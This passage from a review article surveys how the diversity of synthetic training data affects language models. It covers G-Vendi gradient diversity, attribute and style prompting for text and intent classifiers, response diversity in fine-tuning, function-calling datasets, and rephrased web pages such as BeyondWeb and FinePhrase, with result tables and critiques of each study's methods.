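G-Vendi depends on the proxy model, because the gradient measures how an example would change the proxy, not the student. Jung and colleagues tried two other proxies on math subsets of 10,000 examples. The rank correlation between G-Vendi and the students' performance was 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, against 0.90 with the usual proxy. It fell to 0.77 with the version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Changing the model family therefore made little difference, but using a proxy without instruction training would lose much of G-Vendi's advantage.

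Larger students also seem to benefit from data that a small proxy rates as diverse. Three students of different families and sizes did better when trained on subsets with higher G-Vendi scores, and the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter student varied by up to 25.4%, though the test had only five subsets. All the proxies had a billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether they can still distinguish between problems that are far too hard for them.

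Like ordinary Vendi scores, G-Vendi scores are comparable only between datasets of the same size. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the logarithm of the Vendi score rises on average as a sample grows. Scores from datasets of different sizes can therefore mislead. In the comparison of personas with example problems, DiversePersona's G-Vendi score at 50,000 problems (87.9) is well above DiverseReason's at 10,000 (63.2), yet students trained on DiversePersona did worse. Jung and colleagues add that G-Vendi can't rank two datasets from different sources, because it ignores quality.

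Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, provide independent evidence that gradients contain information that text measures miss. They measured the value of each group of synthetic examples both by training a model on the whole group and by averaging the effects of training on each example alone. The two values differ when examples push the parameters in different directions, because some of their effects cancel. The spread of the gradients within a group predicted the size of this difference with a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.63. The correlation reached at most 0.48 for the Vendi score of embeddings and 0.57 for the compression ratio.

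The data included rephrased web pages as well as reasoning problems, so the finding isn't limited to math. But it concerns the error of scoring examples one at a time, and doesn't show that training on a group of examples with more varied gradients produces a better student model.

Math is unusually well suited to generating varied synthetic data because a problem has one right answer. A developer can ask for strange new problems and discard those on which several solutions disagree. Even this filter may be stricter than necessary. When Toshniwal and colleagues removed 6% to 12% of their solutions for faulty reasoning, accuracy didn't improve, and they found that fine-tuning tolerated up to 20% low-quality solutions. Errors that come with unusual requests would be much harder to find in an essay on medieval trade, which has no final answer to compare.

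The narrow format also makes it clearer which variety matters. A student loses nothing by ignoring the names and setting in a word problem, but in general text the setting is often what it should learn. If a pretraining corpus replaced a page about a chemist diluting an acid with another page about flour, it would lose facts about acids, even if both pages explained the same calculation. So the failure of personas in math doesn't imply that they fail in pretraining, where Chen and colleagues found that styles and personas together improved the student. *Spokes* (2026) has since applied G-Vendi to selecting pretraining text, where there are no solutions to check and the proxy has to work on text of every kind.

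## Fine-tuning on generated examples: topic, style and too much variety

Varying the names and settings in math problems adds little if the reasoning stays the same, but varying tone or setting may help when training a text classifier. A model that sorts news articles or customer messages has to learn which features of a text reveal its category. If an irrelevant feature happens to appear mostly with one category in the training data, the model can mistake it for a sign of that category.

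### Attributes in the prompt

In an early test, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*) had GPT-3.5 write training texts for four classification tasks: sorting New York Times articles, Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and StackExchange questions into 23 to 50 categories. The plain prompt named only the category. Their method, AttrPrompt, added randomly chosen attributes. For news, these were a subtopic, location, writing style and length, with 600 combinations per category. They also removed subtopics that fit a second category, such as the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which fits both "economy" and "international business".

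They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on equal numbers of texts from each source. The table shows its percent accuracy on real test texts and the cost of generating 1,000 examples.

| | News | Reviews | Reddit | StackExchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, plain prompt | 75.5 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Accuracy, AttrPrompt | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
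| Accuracy, real training data | 83.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 67.6 |
| Cost, plain prompt | $0.76 | $0.77 | $0.65 | $0.69 |
| Cost, AttrPrompt | $1.05 | $0.87 | $0.84 | $0.90 |

AttrPrompt's longer prompts cost 13% to 38% more per text, but on all four tasks, spending 5% of the plain dataset's cost on AttrPrompt texts gave the student at least the same accuracy as the whole plain dataset. For news, 5% of the cost is about $0.34, which pays for roughly 330 articles, or 13 per category instead of 350. Raising the temperature instead improved the plain prompt's accuracy on news by less than a point.

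Yu and colleagues also fixed one attribute at a time, for example by setting every article in Asia. Accuracy fell for most values. When they fixed all the attributes at once, each at the value that had worked best alone, the student model did much worse than with random attributes, so variety mattered more than finding a good value. But AttrPrompt varies subject matter and style together, so its accuracy gains don't show which kind of variety a classifier needs.

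### Varying style without topic

Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, varied the two separately. Their task was intent classification, in which a model has to work out from each message to a chatbot what the user wants, such as to find a bus or reserve a hotel. They used a public dataset with 19 intents and a private one with 11 intents from a real trip-planning chatbot. They generated training dialogues without using any human-labeled examples:

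1. A language model proposes plausible sequences of one to four intents, such as searching for a hotel and then reserving it.
2. For each intent, GPT-4.1-mini continues the dialogue by one to five turns. The prompt contains a definition of the intent, the dialogue so far and randomly chosen attributes.
3. A language model reads each user message and names its intent. If the answer differs from the intended one, the researchers discard the message. This removed 7% of the turns for the public dataset and 9% for the private one.

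The topic attributes are details of the request, such as the number of travelers, the cities or "a hotel with free breakfast". The style attributes describe whether the user writes in polite, grammatical questions, a few keywords, commands, slang with emojis or an aggressive tone.

A one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the full synthetic datasets correctly classified 76.5% of the private test messages and 81.7% of the public ones. With human-labeled training data it reached 84.3% and 87.5%, so its accuracy with synthetic data was 90.7% and 93.3% as high. For DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model, these ratios were 86% and 90%. When every intent counted equally, Llama scored higher on the private dataset with synthetic data (0.788) than with human-labeled data (0.728). Four of the 11 intents had fewer than 35 human-labeled examples each, and a generator can write as many as needed.

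To compare the attributes, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues generated 1,000 dialogues per condition from the same sequences of intents. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Attributes in the prompt | Llama, private | Llama, public | DistilRoBERTa, private | DistilRoBERTa, public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.0 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 79.5 |
| None, but with mislabeled messages removed | 68.8 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 80.8 |
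| Topic | 71.5 | 76.6 | 59.5 | 76.4 |
| Style | 75.1 | 78.1 | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| Topic and style | 72.2 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 78.5 |

Style attributes gave higher accuracy than topic attributes for both students on both datasets, by 1.5 to 6.7 points. Topic attributes helped Llama but made DistilRoBERTa less accurate than it was with no attributes. Adding topic attributes to style attributes lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of student and dataset.

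Style helped DistilRoBERTa only slightly, however, and removing mislabeled messages from the data without attributes helped almost as much. The figures are averages over three to five training runs, but the paper gives no error margins, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

The topic attributes also added little topical variety because, according to the paper, they mostly changed names and numbers. A student model learns much the same thing about the intent to reserve a hotel from a request for one in Vienna as from a request for one in Mumbai. AttrPrompt's subtopics add more variety, since an article on defense spending and one on the national debt share less vocabulary. The result therefore doesn't show that classifiers can do without varied subject matter.

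G-Vendi, the gradient-based measure that predicted students' performance well in math, was less useful here. On the private dataset it was 9.21 without attributes, 9.36 with topic, 9.46 with style and 9.54 with both. The score was higher with topic than without attributes, but DistilRoBERTa did 3.9 points worse when fine-tuned on the topic data, even though it was also the proxy model used to compute the gradients.

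### How style can give away the answer

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues think style matters because a classifier may learn to recognize an intent from how the generator happens to phrase it.

| Intent | Typical generated message | Possible real message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a booking | Could you please move my reservation to Friday? | need friday not thursday |
| Report a problem | I'm disappointed to find that the shower doesn't work. | Could you please send someone? The shower is broken. |

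Suppose "please" occurs in 90% of the generated booking changes and 10% of the generated complaints. A student that relies only on "please" classifies 90% of a balanced training set correctly without learning anything about bookings or showers. If real users write "please" equally often in both kinds of message, the same rule is right only half the time, and it gets both real messages in the table wrong.

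The program can break this link by drawing style attributes independently of the intent. "Please" then becomes about equally common in both intents, so the student has to use the rest of the message. Having many styles wouldn't help if each one still appeared with only one intent.

The plain-prompt news articles from 2023 contain a similar false cue. Those about tennis were more often set in Oceania than in North America, while the reverse was true of the real articles. A student could learn that a mention of Australia means tennis. AttrPrompt's random locations prevent this. With AttrPrompt, the average similarity between news articles in the same category fell from 0.57 to 0.47, but the similarity between articles in different categories rose from 0.10 to 0.16, because they now shared locations and styles. Average similarity over the whole dataset therefore rose from 0.135 to 0.182, so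 the better training set counts as less diverse by this score.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic messages for two intents and human messages for all the others. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed messages and false alarms, fell to 0.38 for those two intents, from 0.84 when all the training data was synthetic. The classifier had apparently learned to identify the two intents by the generator's style.

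This is good evidence that classifiers rely on style when it is perfectly tied to a category, and a reason not to use synthetic data only for the rare categories in a human dataset. It is weaker evidence about purely synthetic datasets. The same generator writes the examples for every intent in those datasets, so its general style doesn't help the student tell intents apart. Only smaller differences in style between intents could mislead the student, and the paper doesn't measure them.

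Style attributes might also help for the simpler reason that real users write in keywords and slang, and a student fine-tuned only on polite sentences gets no practice with such messages. The missing styles would then be a kind of missing content. Style attributes helped both students more on the private dataset, where users' language is more varied than in the public one, but both explanations predict that.

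The researchers also tried rewriting the messages after generation. They trained some rewriting models on real users' messages and others on generic edits such as changes of tense and synonyms. This could have separated the explanations, because the first kind should do better if closeness to real users is what matters. With Llama as the student, the best model of the first kind did better on the public dataset (79.0% compared with 76.0%) but worse on the private one (71.2% compared with 73.6%). Putting style attributes in the original prompt worked better than all the rewriting models on the private dataset and all but one on the public dataset.

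### More variety, further from the target

More variety can also make a dataset less like the text the student model will face. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* reports in its abstract that moderately diverse data helps when labeled data is scarce, while highly diverse data hurts. The paper used two tasks, writing the last sentence of a five-sentence story and answering questions about long documents. GPT-4o generated the data, and the student models had 124 million to 8 billion parameters.

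For the stories, the researchers varied the number of seed topics from 20 to 10,000 while keeping the number of stories at 30,000. For the questions, they started from the most varied dataset and lowered its diversity by replacing up to 30 questions per document with groups of five paraphrases. They measured test loss, a measure of how poorly a student predicts the human-written answers.

The results depended on how much real data was in the mixture:

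- With only generated data, more diversity mostly lowered the loss, though never to the level reached with real data. This was so even for stories that were more varied than the real ones.
- With 2,204 real question-answer pairs, adding generated pairs generally helped, and the less varied ones helped more, particularly in the 1-billion-parameter model. That model got worse again when generated pairs made up a large share, such as 80%.
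- With 2,000 real stories, the loss gradually rose as the share of generated stories grew, even where they made the mixture more varied.

The paper attributes the harm in the story task to drift, the difference between the generated data and the target data. It measures drift as KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For the stories, the divergence was 2.45 with 20 topics and 3.02 with 10,000. The 20-topic dataset, the least varied, already had about four-fifths of the drift, so diversity can't have caused most of it. The generated endings also differed in length from the real ones.

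Some of the remaining drift probably came from the choice of topics. GPT-4o's list includes "Demon King", "Aliens" and "Dystopia", while the human-written stories are about everyday life. A list of 10,000 everyday topics might have added variety without moving so far from the target. Student models trained only on generated stories still did better with more topics, despite the greater drift. The damage came from mixing stories unlike the target into real data, and there is little sign that variety itself was harmful.

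This drift doesn't explain the results on the questions, where the divergence never exceeded 0.012. But according to the paper's formulas, the paraphrases reworded questions from the human-written dataset and kept the original answers. If so, the least varied datasets also contained the most human material, which could be why they worked better alongside a small amount of real data. In that case, the experiment is weak evidence about how diversity affects this task.

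Test loss also differs from classifier accuracy because it penalizes a student model for giving low probability to the ending a person wrote, even if the model's own ending is just as good. Part of the measured harm may therefore be a change of style rather than a loss of ability.

Strict selection for diversity can also leave too few training examples. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports that its diversity filter shrank the training set, and that a text classifier benefited only when enough examples remained.

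### Varied requests or varied responses

A classifier reads varied messages but only has to produce a label. A chatbot has to write whole responses, and fine-tuning usually trains it to predict only the response, given the request. Li, Li and colleagues, in *From Macro to Micro* (2026), a paper at the AI conference AAAI, compared the effects of variety in the two parts. They collected 117,000 instructions from public datasets and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write new responses to all of them. From this pool they selected sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples, usually with seven levels of diversity per series. They controlled diversity in three ways:

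- **Macroscopic:** They grouped whole texts by their embeddings and drew examples from more or fewer of about 2,000 groups.
- **Mesoscopic:** A language model labeled each text with tags for its intentions, such as checking spelling, and the researchers varied how many kinds of tag a set contained.
- **Microscopic:** They varied how many different tokens a set contained, counting only tokens that occur 10 to 500 times. This leaves out common words such as "the" as well as rare names and typos.

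They applied each method once to the instructions and once to the responses, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on every set. A language model compared each student's answers with those of a student trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. The table shows how much the score changed from the least to the most varied set, estimated from a straight line fitted to the results.

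| Examples | Instructions, macro | Instructions, meso | Instructions, micro | Responses, macro | Responses, meso | Responses, micro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | +2.4 | +4.9 | −5.5 | +0.7 | +3.6 | +5.4 |
| 20,000 | +1.7 | +3.8 | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +6.7 |
| 30,000 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +10.1 |

A wider range of topics and intentions helped a little at every size. Variety in response tokens helped most, while variety in instruction tokens did harm. Li and colleagues say this is because the student learns to write the responses but not the instructions. They suggest that unusual wording in the instructions makes it harder to learn how requests relate to answers, though they didn't test this.

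More varied response tokens gave better students even when the researchers kept all responses near 500 tokens, so response length alone doesn't explain the benefit. Length did correlate with the score more strongly (0.73) than the entropy of the response tokens did (0.58). Differences in length probably explain why distinct-1, which penalizes long texts, correlated with the score at −0.47 although entropy correlated positively.

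The model that wrote the responses also judged the students and might have favored those that resembled it. The longer version of the paper, *From Macro to Micro* (2025), reports the same trend with two other judges and on two benchmarks that don't need a judge.

When the researchers counted words instead of tokens, sets with more variety didn't clearly produce better student models. They think the selection has to use the same units as the student, but selecting with Llama-2's tokenizer still helped a Llama-3 student, whose tokenizer is quite different. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the result supports a particular way of selecting examples more than the general claim that a richer vocabulary helps.

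### Varied tools and arguments

In function calling, a model turns a request such as "What's 50 euros in yen?" into a command for a program, with the right function and arguments. Developers can vary the functions, the wording of the requests or the values of the arguments.

Adding tools with new kinds of function seems to help a great deal. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks that require tools such as search engines and financial databases. Expanding the tools from one field to four, while keeping 12,000 examples, improved results on unfamiliar benchmarks more than increasing the number of search-and-browse tasks from 12,000 to 48,000. The comparison gives the wider data an advantage, because several of the benchmarks need specialized tools that the search tasks never use.

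A second comparison was fairer, since both datasets started with finance tools, grew to 48,000 examples and gained a similar number of new tool combinations. The dataset that stayed within finance brought limited gains that leveled off early, while the one that added other fields kept improving the model. This fits the idea that missing content limits the student. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) likewise found that a wide range of apps matters as the number of training tasks grows.

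Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, focused on wording and arguments. They found that existing datasets mostly use a few common values, such as US dollars for currency. Their method picks a function and its arguments, then writes a matching request. At both stages, a language model proposes several candidates, and a program keeps those that add most to the diversity of the examples so far, provided they pass a realism check. For the requests, the language model also receives the scores and revises its instructions over several rounds.

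In samples of 20 values for the same kind of argument, the new data had an average entropy of 4.32, the maximum for 20 items when measured in bits, so practically every value counted as different. ToolACE, an existing dataset, reached 3.44 after the researchers swapped in new values, which corresponds to about 11 equally common values. Repeatedly asking a model for values gave 1.85, which corresponds to fewer than 4. The method selects for this score, so a high result was expected.

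The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their 1,793 examples and, separately, on samples of the same size from the ToolACE and APIGen datasets. On a standard function-calling benchmark, the model trained on their examples was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 77.8% for ToolACE, 77.1% for APIGen and 38.3% for the model before fine-tuning. It was slightly worse than the other two fine-tuned models at recognizing requests that none of the available functions could handle (92.9%, compared with 95.4% and 97.5%).

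Diversity may not account for the whole lead. The datasets contain different functions, and Greenstein and colleagues added closely related functions as wrong options, which could also have made their student better at choosing the right function. They didn't train a student on the same functions and options without selecting for diversity.

They did find a point at which more variety made the data worse. Some requests need several functions whose arguments have to fit together, such as a flight and a hotel for the same trip. When the researchers diversified the arguments of every function in such a request, the diversity scores rose, but too many of the combinations were implausible. They instead diversified the arguments of one function per request and had a language model fill in the other arguments to match.

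## Rephrased web pages as pretraining data

Rephrasing uses whole web pages as seeds. The generator rewrites an existing page in another form or style, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts on a page already fit together, while separately chosen seeds may not, and there are billions of pages to choose from.

Each text starts from a different document, so the range of topics comes from the web, and the subjects the generator tends to write about hardly matter. Chen and colleagues used 620,000 Wikipedia topics for their textbook passages. FinePhrase, an open dataset of rephrased pages that Hugging Face published in 2026, has 1.35 billion texts in four formats. If each page was rephrased in all four, the dataset draws on nearly 340 million pages.

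With rephrased pages, the risk is repetitive style rather than a narrow range of topics, because the generator gets the same instructions millions of times. The generator can also drop much of a page's content. In Hugging Face's experiments, the rewritten texts ranged from 0.25 to 1.5 times the original length. A rephrased corpus can therefore touch on every topic in its source and still lose most of the detail.

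Maini and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 as WRAP. Nvidia later rephrased about 2 trillion tokens of web text for its Nemotron-CC dataset. According to *BeyondWeb*, by 2025 the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all reported using or benefiting from rephrasing.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* provides independent evidence that rephrased pages are safer training data than textbooks generated from keywords. It reports that training on rephrased text didn't degrade models at foreseeable scales, while training on textbook-style data alone led to notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially with small data budgets. The best share of rephrased text in the training mixture was usually around 30%.

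### One page in three formats

Niklaus and colleagues, who built FinePhrase, published several versions of an article about Paul Revere Williams, a Los Angeles architect. They generated the versions with SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model.

| Format | What the prompt asks for | What the generator wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math problem | A word problem using numbers from the page, with a step-by-step solution | The question of who Williams was, answered with a short biography. It mentions more than 2,500 buildings, some 2,000 of them in Los Angeles. |
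| FAQ | Questions a reader might have, with direct answers | Short paragraphs with headings such as "Celebrity Clients" and "Signature Staircase", but no questions |
| Table | The key information in a table, then one question and answer | One column with the names of seven clients, and a question about which celebrities used his designs. The answer names an eighth client who isn't in the table. |

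The three texts repeat some facts, but each keeps details that the other two leave out. Only the first gives the number of buildings in Los Angeles, only the second describes the curved staircases, and only the third lists Cary Grant. Rephrasing a page in several formats can therefore preserve more of its content than using one format, as well as vary the style.

None of the three texts follows its prompt properly. SmolLM2 often had this problem, but it still produced the best training data of the six model families in the study.

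### BeyondWeb

DatologyAI, which published the BeyondWeb paper in August 2025, sells data curation and includes BeyondWeb in its product, so it has a commercial interest in the results. BeyondWeb started from high-quality pages selected from DCLM, a large public collection of filtered web text. Its generators turned pages into questions and answers, changed their tone (for example, to sound more like teaching) or reorganized them to pack in more information.

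DatologyAI compared BeyondWeb with other synthetic datasets by training student models on mixtures of 40% synthetic text and 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent, on 14 benchmarks.

| Synthetic part of the mixture | Styles | 1-billion-parameter student, 1 trillion tokens | 3-billion-parameter student, 180 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
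| None (RedPajama only) | – | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| Cosmopedia | Textbooks, blog posts and stories | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| WRAP | Questions and answers only | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron-Synth (the best part of Nvidia's synthetic data) | Five kinds of rephrasing | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| BeyondWeb | Several kinds of rephrasing | 57.4 | 60.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb scored 63.7%, 2.6 points more than one trained with Nemotron-Synth. The BeyondWeb model needed 23 billion tokens to match the score reached after 180 billion tokens with RedPajama.

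DatologyAI concludes that using several rephrasing strategies is critical for synthetic data to keep helping over trillions of tokens. The table is consistent with this, because both datasets with several kinds of rephrasing beat WRAP, which has only questions and answers. But the WRAP texts came from RedPajama, while the other two rephrased datasets came from carefully selected pages, and DatologyAI reports that better source pages produce better synthetic data.

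The table also shows no sign that a single style helps less when a model reads more of it. The smaller student read about 400 billion tokens of questions and answers and the larger one about 72 billion, and both scored 1.8 points higher than with RedPajama alone. However, the students differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token budget.

Only 2.7% of web text is conversational, although chat is one of the main uses of language models. In the paper, adding more conversational text improved the students, but the benefit leveled off quickly as its share grew. Having a generator continue existing pages helped little more than repeating the pages.

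Independent confirmation is limited because DatologyAI hasn't released the dataset. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts inspired by it, one asking for a continuation of the page and the other for a summary. Models trained on the output of either prompt did no better than models trained on unaltered DCLM text. The full mixture, which they didn't test, may work better.

Arcee AI, an American developer, used data from DatologyAI's platform, including BeyondWeb, for its AFM-4.5B model. DatologyAI's team also co-wrote the 2026 technical report on Arcee's Trinity Large. Niklaus and colleagues list Trinity Large among models pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

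### Ninety experiments on rephrasing

The FinePhrase study, from April 2026, is the most systematic public comparison of rephrasing methods. Hugging Face, which led it, counts 90 experiments and more than a trillion generated tokens. The researchers varied four things:

- **The prompt:** They took eight prompts from earlier projects and wrote new ones.
- **The generator:** They used six model families, with sizes from 135 million to 27 billion parameters.
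- **The source pages:** These came from DCLM, Cosmopedia and two parts of Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus. FineWeb-HQ contains the pages with the highest scores for educational value, and FineWeb-LQ those with the lowest.
- **The original text in the mixture:** They tried the same four collections, and also trained students on synthetic text alone.

In the standard setup, Gemma-3-1B rephrased FineWeb-HQ pages into about 10.5 billion tokens. A student model with 1.2 billion parameters was trained from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half from the original FineWeb-HQ. The researchers averaged its results over 12 benchmarks. The scores are evidently on an adjusted scale, since these students score about 6 on PIQA, a two-choice test where guessing would get half the questions right.

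Most configurations had only one training run. To measure how much scores vary by chance, Niklaus and colleagues did a separate set of 72 runs with different random starting values and data orders. Scores for the same data had a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.49 points, depending on the student's size and the data. Two configurations whose single runs differ by half a point may therefore be equally good.

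### Which formats helped

The table shows the results for different prompts in the standard setup. SQuAD v2 is a reading test with questions about short passages.

| Training data | Average score | SQuAD v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM only | 13.77 | 42.56 |
| FineWeb-HQ only | 11.82 | 34.54 |
| FineWeb-HQ with math problems | 15.31 | 53.81 |
| … with tables | 14.83 | 47.37 |
| … with varied questions and answers | 14.58 | 51.65 |
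| … with FAQs | 14.45 | 50.20 |
| … with tutorials | 14.30 | 45.49 |
| … with continuations | 13.73 | 43.27 |
| … with Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 | 42.90 |
| … with summaries | 13.01 | 39.55 |
| … with textbook-style passages | 11.81 | 34.45 |

The same generator produced all the synthetic datasets from the same source collection. Their scores still differ by up to 3.5 points, so what the generator does with a page clearly matters. Math problems helped most, while textbook-style passages didn't improve on the original pages.

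Niklaus and colleagues conclude that structured, educational formats work best. They report four new formats, all of which beat DCLM, but Hugging Face's longer online account shows that the team tried nine. The other five (articles, commentaries, discussions, explanations and narratives) were no better than DCLM. Explanations are surely educational too, so the conclusion is more useful for describing the successful formats than for predicting which formats will succeed.

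Some of the advantage may also come from the format of the rephrased texts, because those that pair a question with an answer resemble the SQuAD v2 benchmark. SQuAD v2 makes up only a twelfth of the average, but it accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points by which math problems beat DCLM, and for nearly all of the 0.7-point lead of the FAQs. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing general data quality with a good match to the benchmark's format.

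### What the original text adds

Student models trained on synthetic text alone did worse than those also trained on original pages. The difference was large for tutorials (12.32 compared with 14.30) and tiny for math problems (15.20 compared with 15.31). The original half of the mix came from the same collection as the pages used to generate the synthetic half, so it added no new subject areas, but it restored human styles and details that the generator had left out.

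A small amount of original text may be enough. With SmolLM2 as the generator, the average score over four formats rose from 15.1 with 10% synthetic text to 16.8 with 60%, and was still 16.7 with 90%. Both 60% and 90% are well above the 30% that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found best, so the best share evidently depends on the setup.

The benefit of rephrasing also depends on the source. The next table compares four collections, using the tutorial prompt. The second column gives the student model's score after training on the collection alone. The third gives its score when tutorials written from the same collection replace half of it. The last gives its score when it trains on those tutorials together with original FineWeb-HQ pages.

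| Collection | Alone | Half replaced by tutorials | Tutorials with FineWeb-HQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-HQ | 11.82 | 14.30 | 14.30 |
| DCLM | 13.77 | 13.69 | 14.77 |
| FineWeb-LQ | 8.83 | 9.63 | 12.99 |
| Cosmopedia | 10.33 | 10.36 | 13.88 |

Replacing half of a collection with tutorials raised the score by 2.5 points for FineWeb-HQ and 0.8 for FineWeb-LQ, but had no effect for DCLM or Cosmopedia. Most of the study's experiments used FineWeb-HQ, so they may overstate how much rephrasing helps with other collections.

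The last column suggests that pages a quality filter would discard can still be useful when good pages are scarce. Tutorials written from the worst pages, combined with good original pages, scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good original pages alone. The highest score came from combining DCLM tutorials with FineWeb-HQ. Part of that gain could come from using two different collections, and a mixture of both without rephrasing would have tested this.

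Hugging Face describes rephrasing as trading common sense for factual knowledge. Almost every model trained on rephrased text scored below the model trained on DCLM on PIQA and on HellaSwag, which tests how everyday scenes continue. But most of those models were trained on no DCLM text. A model trained on FineWeb-HQ alone scored 7.51 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.25 for DCLM, and adding any of the four new formats to FineWeb-HQ gave scores between 7.38 and 7.71. When tutorials replaced half of the DCLM text, the score was 9.16.

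So most of the deficit comes from the choice of pages. A filter for educational value removes much of the text about daily life, and FineWeb-LQ, which consists of pages with low educational scores, reaches 8.95 on the same test. Rephrasing doesn't restore the missing content, because a generator working from science pages has no everyday scenes to rewrite. Rephrasing also lowers the score when no original text remains, as students trained only on FineWeb-HQ tutorials scored 6.39.

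### Larger generators wrote better math

With simple prompts, the students' average scores didn't improve once the generator had more than about a billion parameters, but two of the benchmarks moved in opposite directions. These are the results for math problems written by Gemma 3 models of five sizes:

| Generator's parameters | Average score | GSM8K (grade-school math) | SQuAD v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
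| 270 million | 13.80 | 10.60 | 44.42 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 12.36 | 53.81 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 13.51 | 46.03 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 13.96 | 43.39 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 14.30 | 42.08 |

The student's math score rose with every increase in the generator's size. The largest generator's student had a lower average score than the 1-billion-parameter generator's student only because it did much worse on SQuAD v2. A developer who wants to teach a model math might still prefer the larger generator if the cost is acceptable.

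The study also tested a much more complicated prompt, which asks the generator to plan its rewrite like an expert before starting. With this prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 1-billion one (14.58 compared with 13.73), and larger models did no better than the 4-billion one.

Small generators use far less compute per token. SmolLM2-1.7B generated FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 GPU-hours, which is more than 13 times as many tokens per GPU-hour as Mixtral produced for Cosmopedia.

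### When the messier data won

SmolLM2 was the best generator in the study, although it was among the worst at following instructions. Averaged over the four new formats, students trained on its texts scored 16.55, compared with 14.49 for those trained on texts from Qwen3, a newer model family. Students of the other four families scored between 14.72 and 15.54. Hugging Face reports that SmolLM2 gave the best results with every prompt tested.

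Qwen3's math problems look much better:

| Math problems | SmolLM2 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts with a complete solution (SmolLM2) or separate problem and solution sections (Qwen3) | 68% | 100% |
| Length in tokens | 4 to 4,000 | 100 to 2,600 |
| Texts without a single digit | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct equations | 57.3% | 78.9% |
| Different openings in 10,000 texts | 1,897 | 40 |

Niklaus and colleagues attribute Qwen3's poor result to template collapse, meaning that a generator's output is so uniform that the student soon has little left to learn from it. They conclude that in pretraining data, variety matters more than following the format. If they are right, the result is direct evidence that repeated patterns harm a student even when the topics vary.

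Their measure of uniformity is crude, however. They count two openings as the same if the first ten characters match, and 7,619 of Qwen3's 10,000 texts begin with the heading "Problem:", which is exactly ten characters long when the two asterisks that mark it as bold are included. The count therefore shows that Qwen3 usually uses the same heading, but it doesn't measure how similar the problems that follow are. By the same measure, 3,235 of SmolLM2's texts share an opening.

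The other model families don't follow the pattern closely either. Gemma 3 had almost as many different openings as SmolLM2 (1,857), but its students had the second-lowest average. Falcon 3 had only 476, but its students had the second-highest average. The comparison is loose because the openings come from the math prompt alone, while the averages cover four prompts. Six model families are also too few to establish a connection.

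Another possible explanation is that SmolLM2 preserves more of the page when it fails to write a math problem. Qwen3's published sample is a short problem about a disc that rotates 120 times a minute. SmolLM2's is a list of heart-monitoring devices and what each one does, so a student can still learn some medicine from it. The biography of Paul Revere Williams, another failed math problem, also kept the facts. If so, Qwen3's data would suffer from missing content, which the researchers' counts of openings and sections can't detect.

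The benchmark results fit this explanation. More than half of SmolLM2's 2.06-point lead over Qwen3 comes from SQuAD v2, and almost none comes from GSM8K. The explanation would also fit the Gemma results if larger models follow the math prompt more strictly and so discard more of the page. Niklaus and colleagues mention another possible cause, that SmolLM2's fine-tuning data included rewriting tasks.

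An inexpensive experiment could separate some of these causes by using a program to remove the headings from Qwen3's texts, or replace them with random alternatives, before the student trains on them. The student should improve if the repeated headings were the problem, but the change should make little difference if the problem is that Qwen3 discards too much of each page.

The errors in SmolLM2's data did no visible harm, but the student models could barely solve math problems anyway. They scored 10.87 on GSM8K with DCLM alone and 11.71 with SmolLM2's data. A stronger student might learn wrong arithmetic from this dataset, since more than two-fifths of its equations are false.

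### Several styles at once

Hugging Face tested mixing prompts, mixing generator families and doing both, and no mixture was significantly better than the best single prompt and generator. The mixtures' scores were close to the average of their components' scores, although combining several styles should help if uniform style is the main danger of rephrasing.

An average result means that variety itself neither helped nor hurt. Chen and colleagues, however, found that adding styles and personas improved student models trained on textbook passages. This may be because a new style or reader could also lead their generator to new content, whereas a rephrased web page takes its content from the original in any style. Half of the training text in Hugging Face's experiments was also unrephrased web text, which already varies in style.

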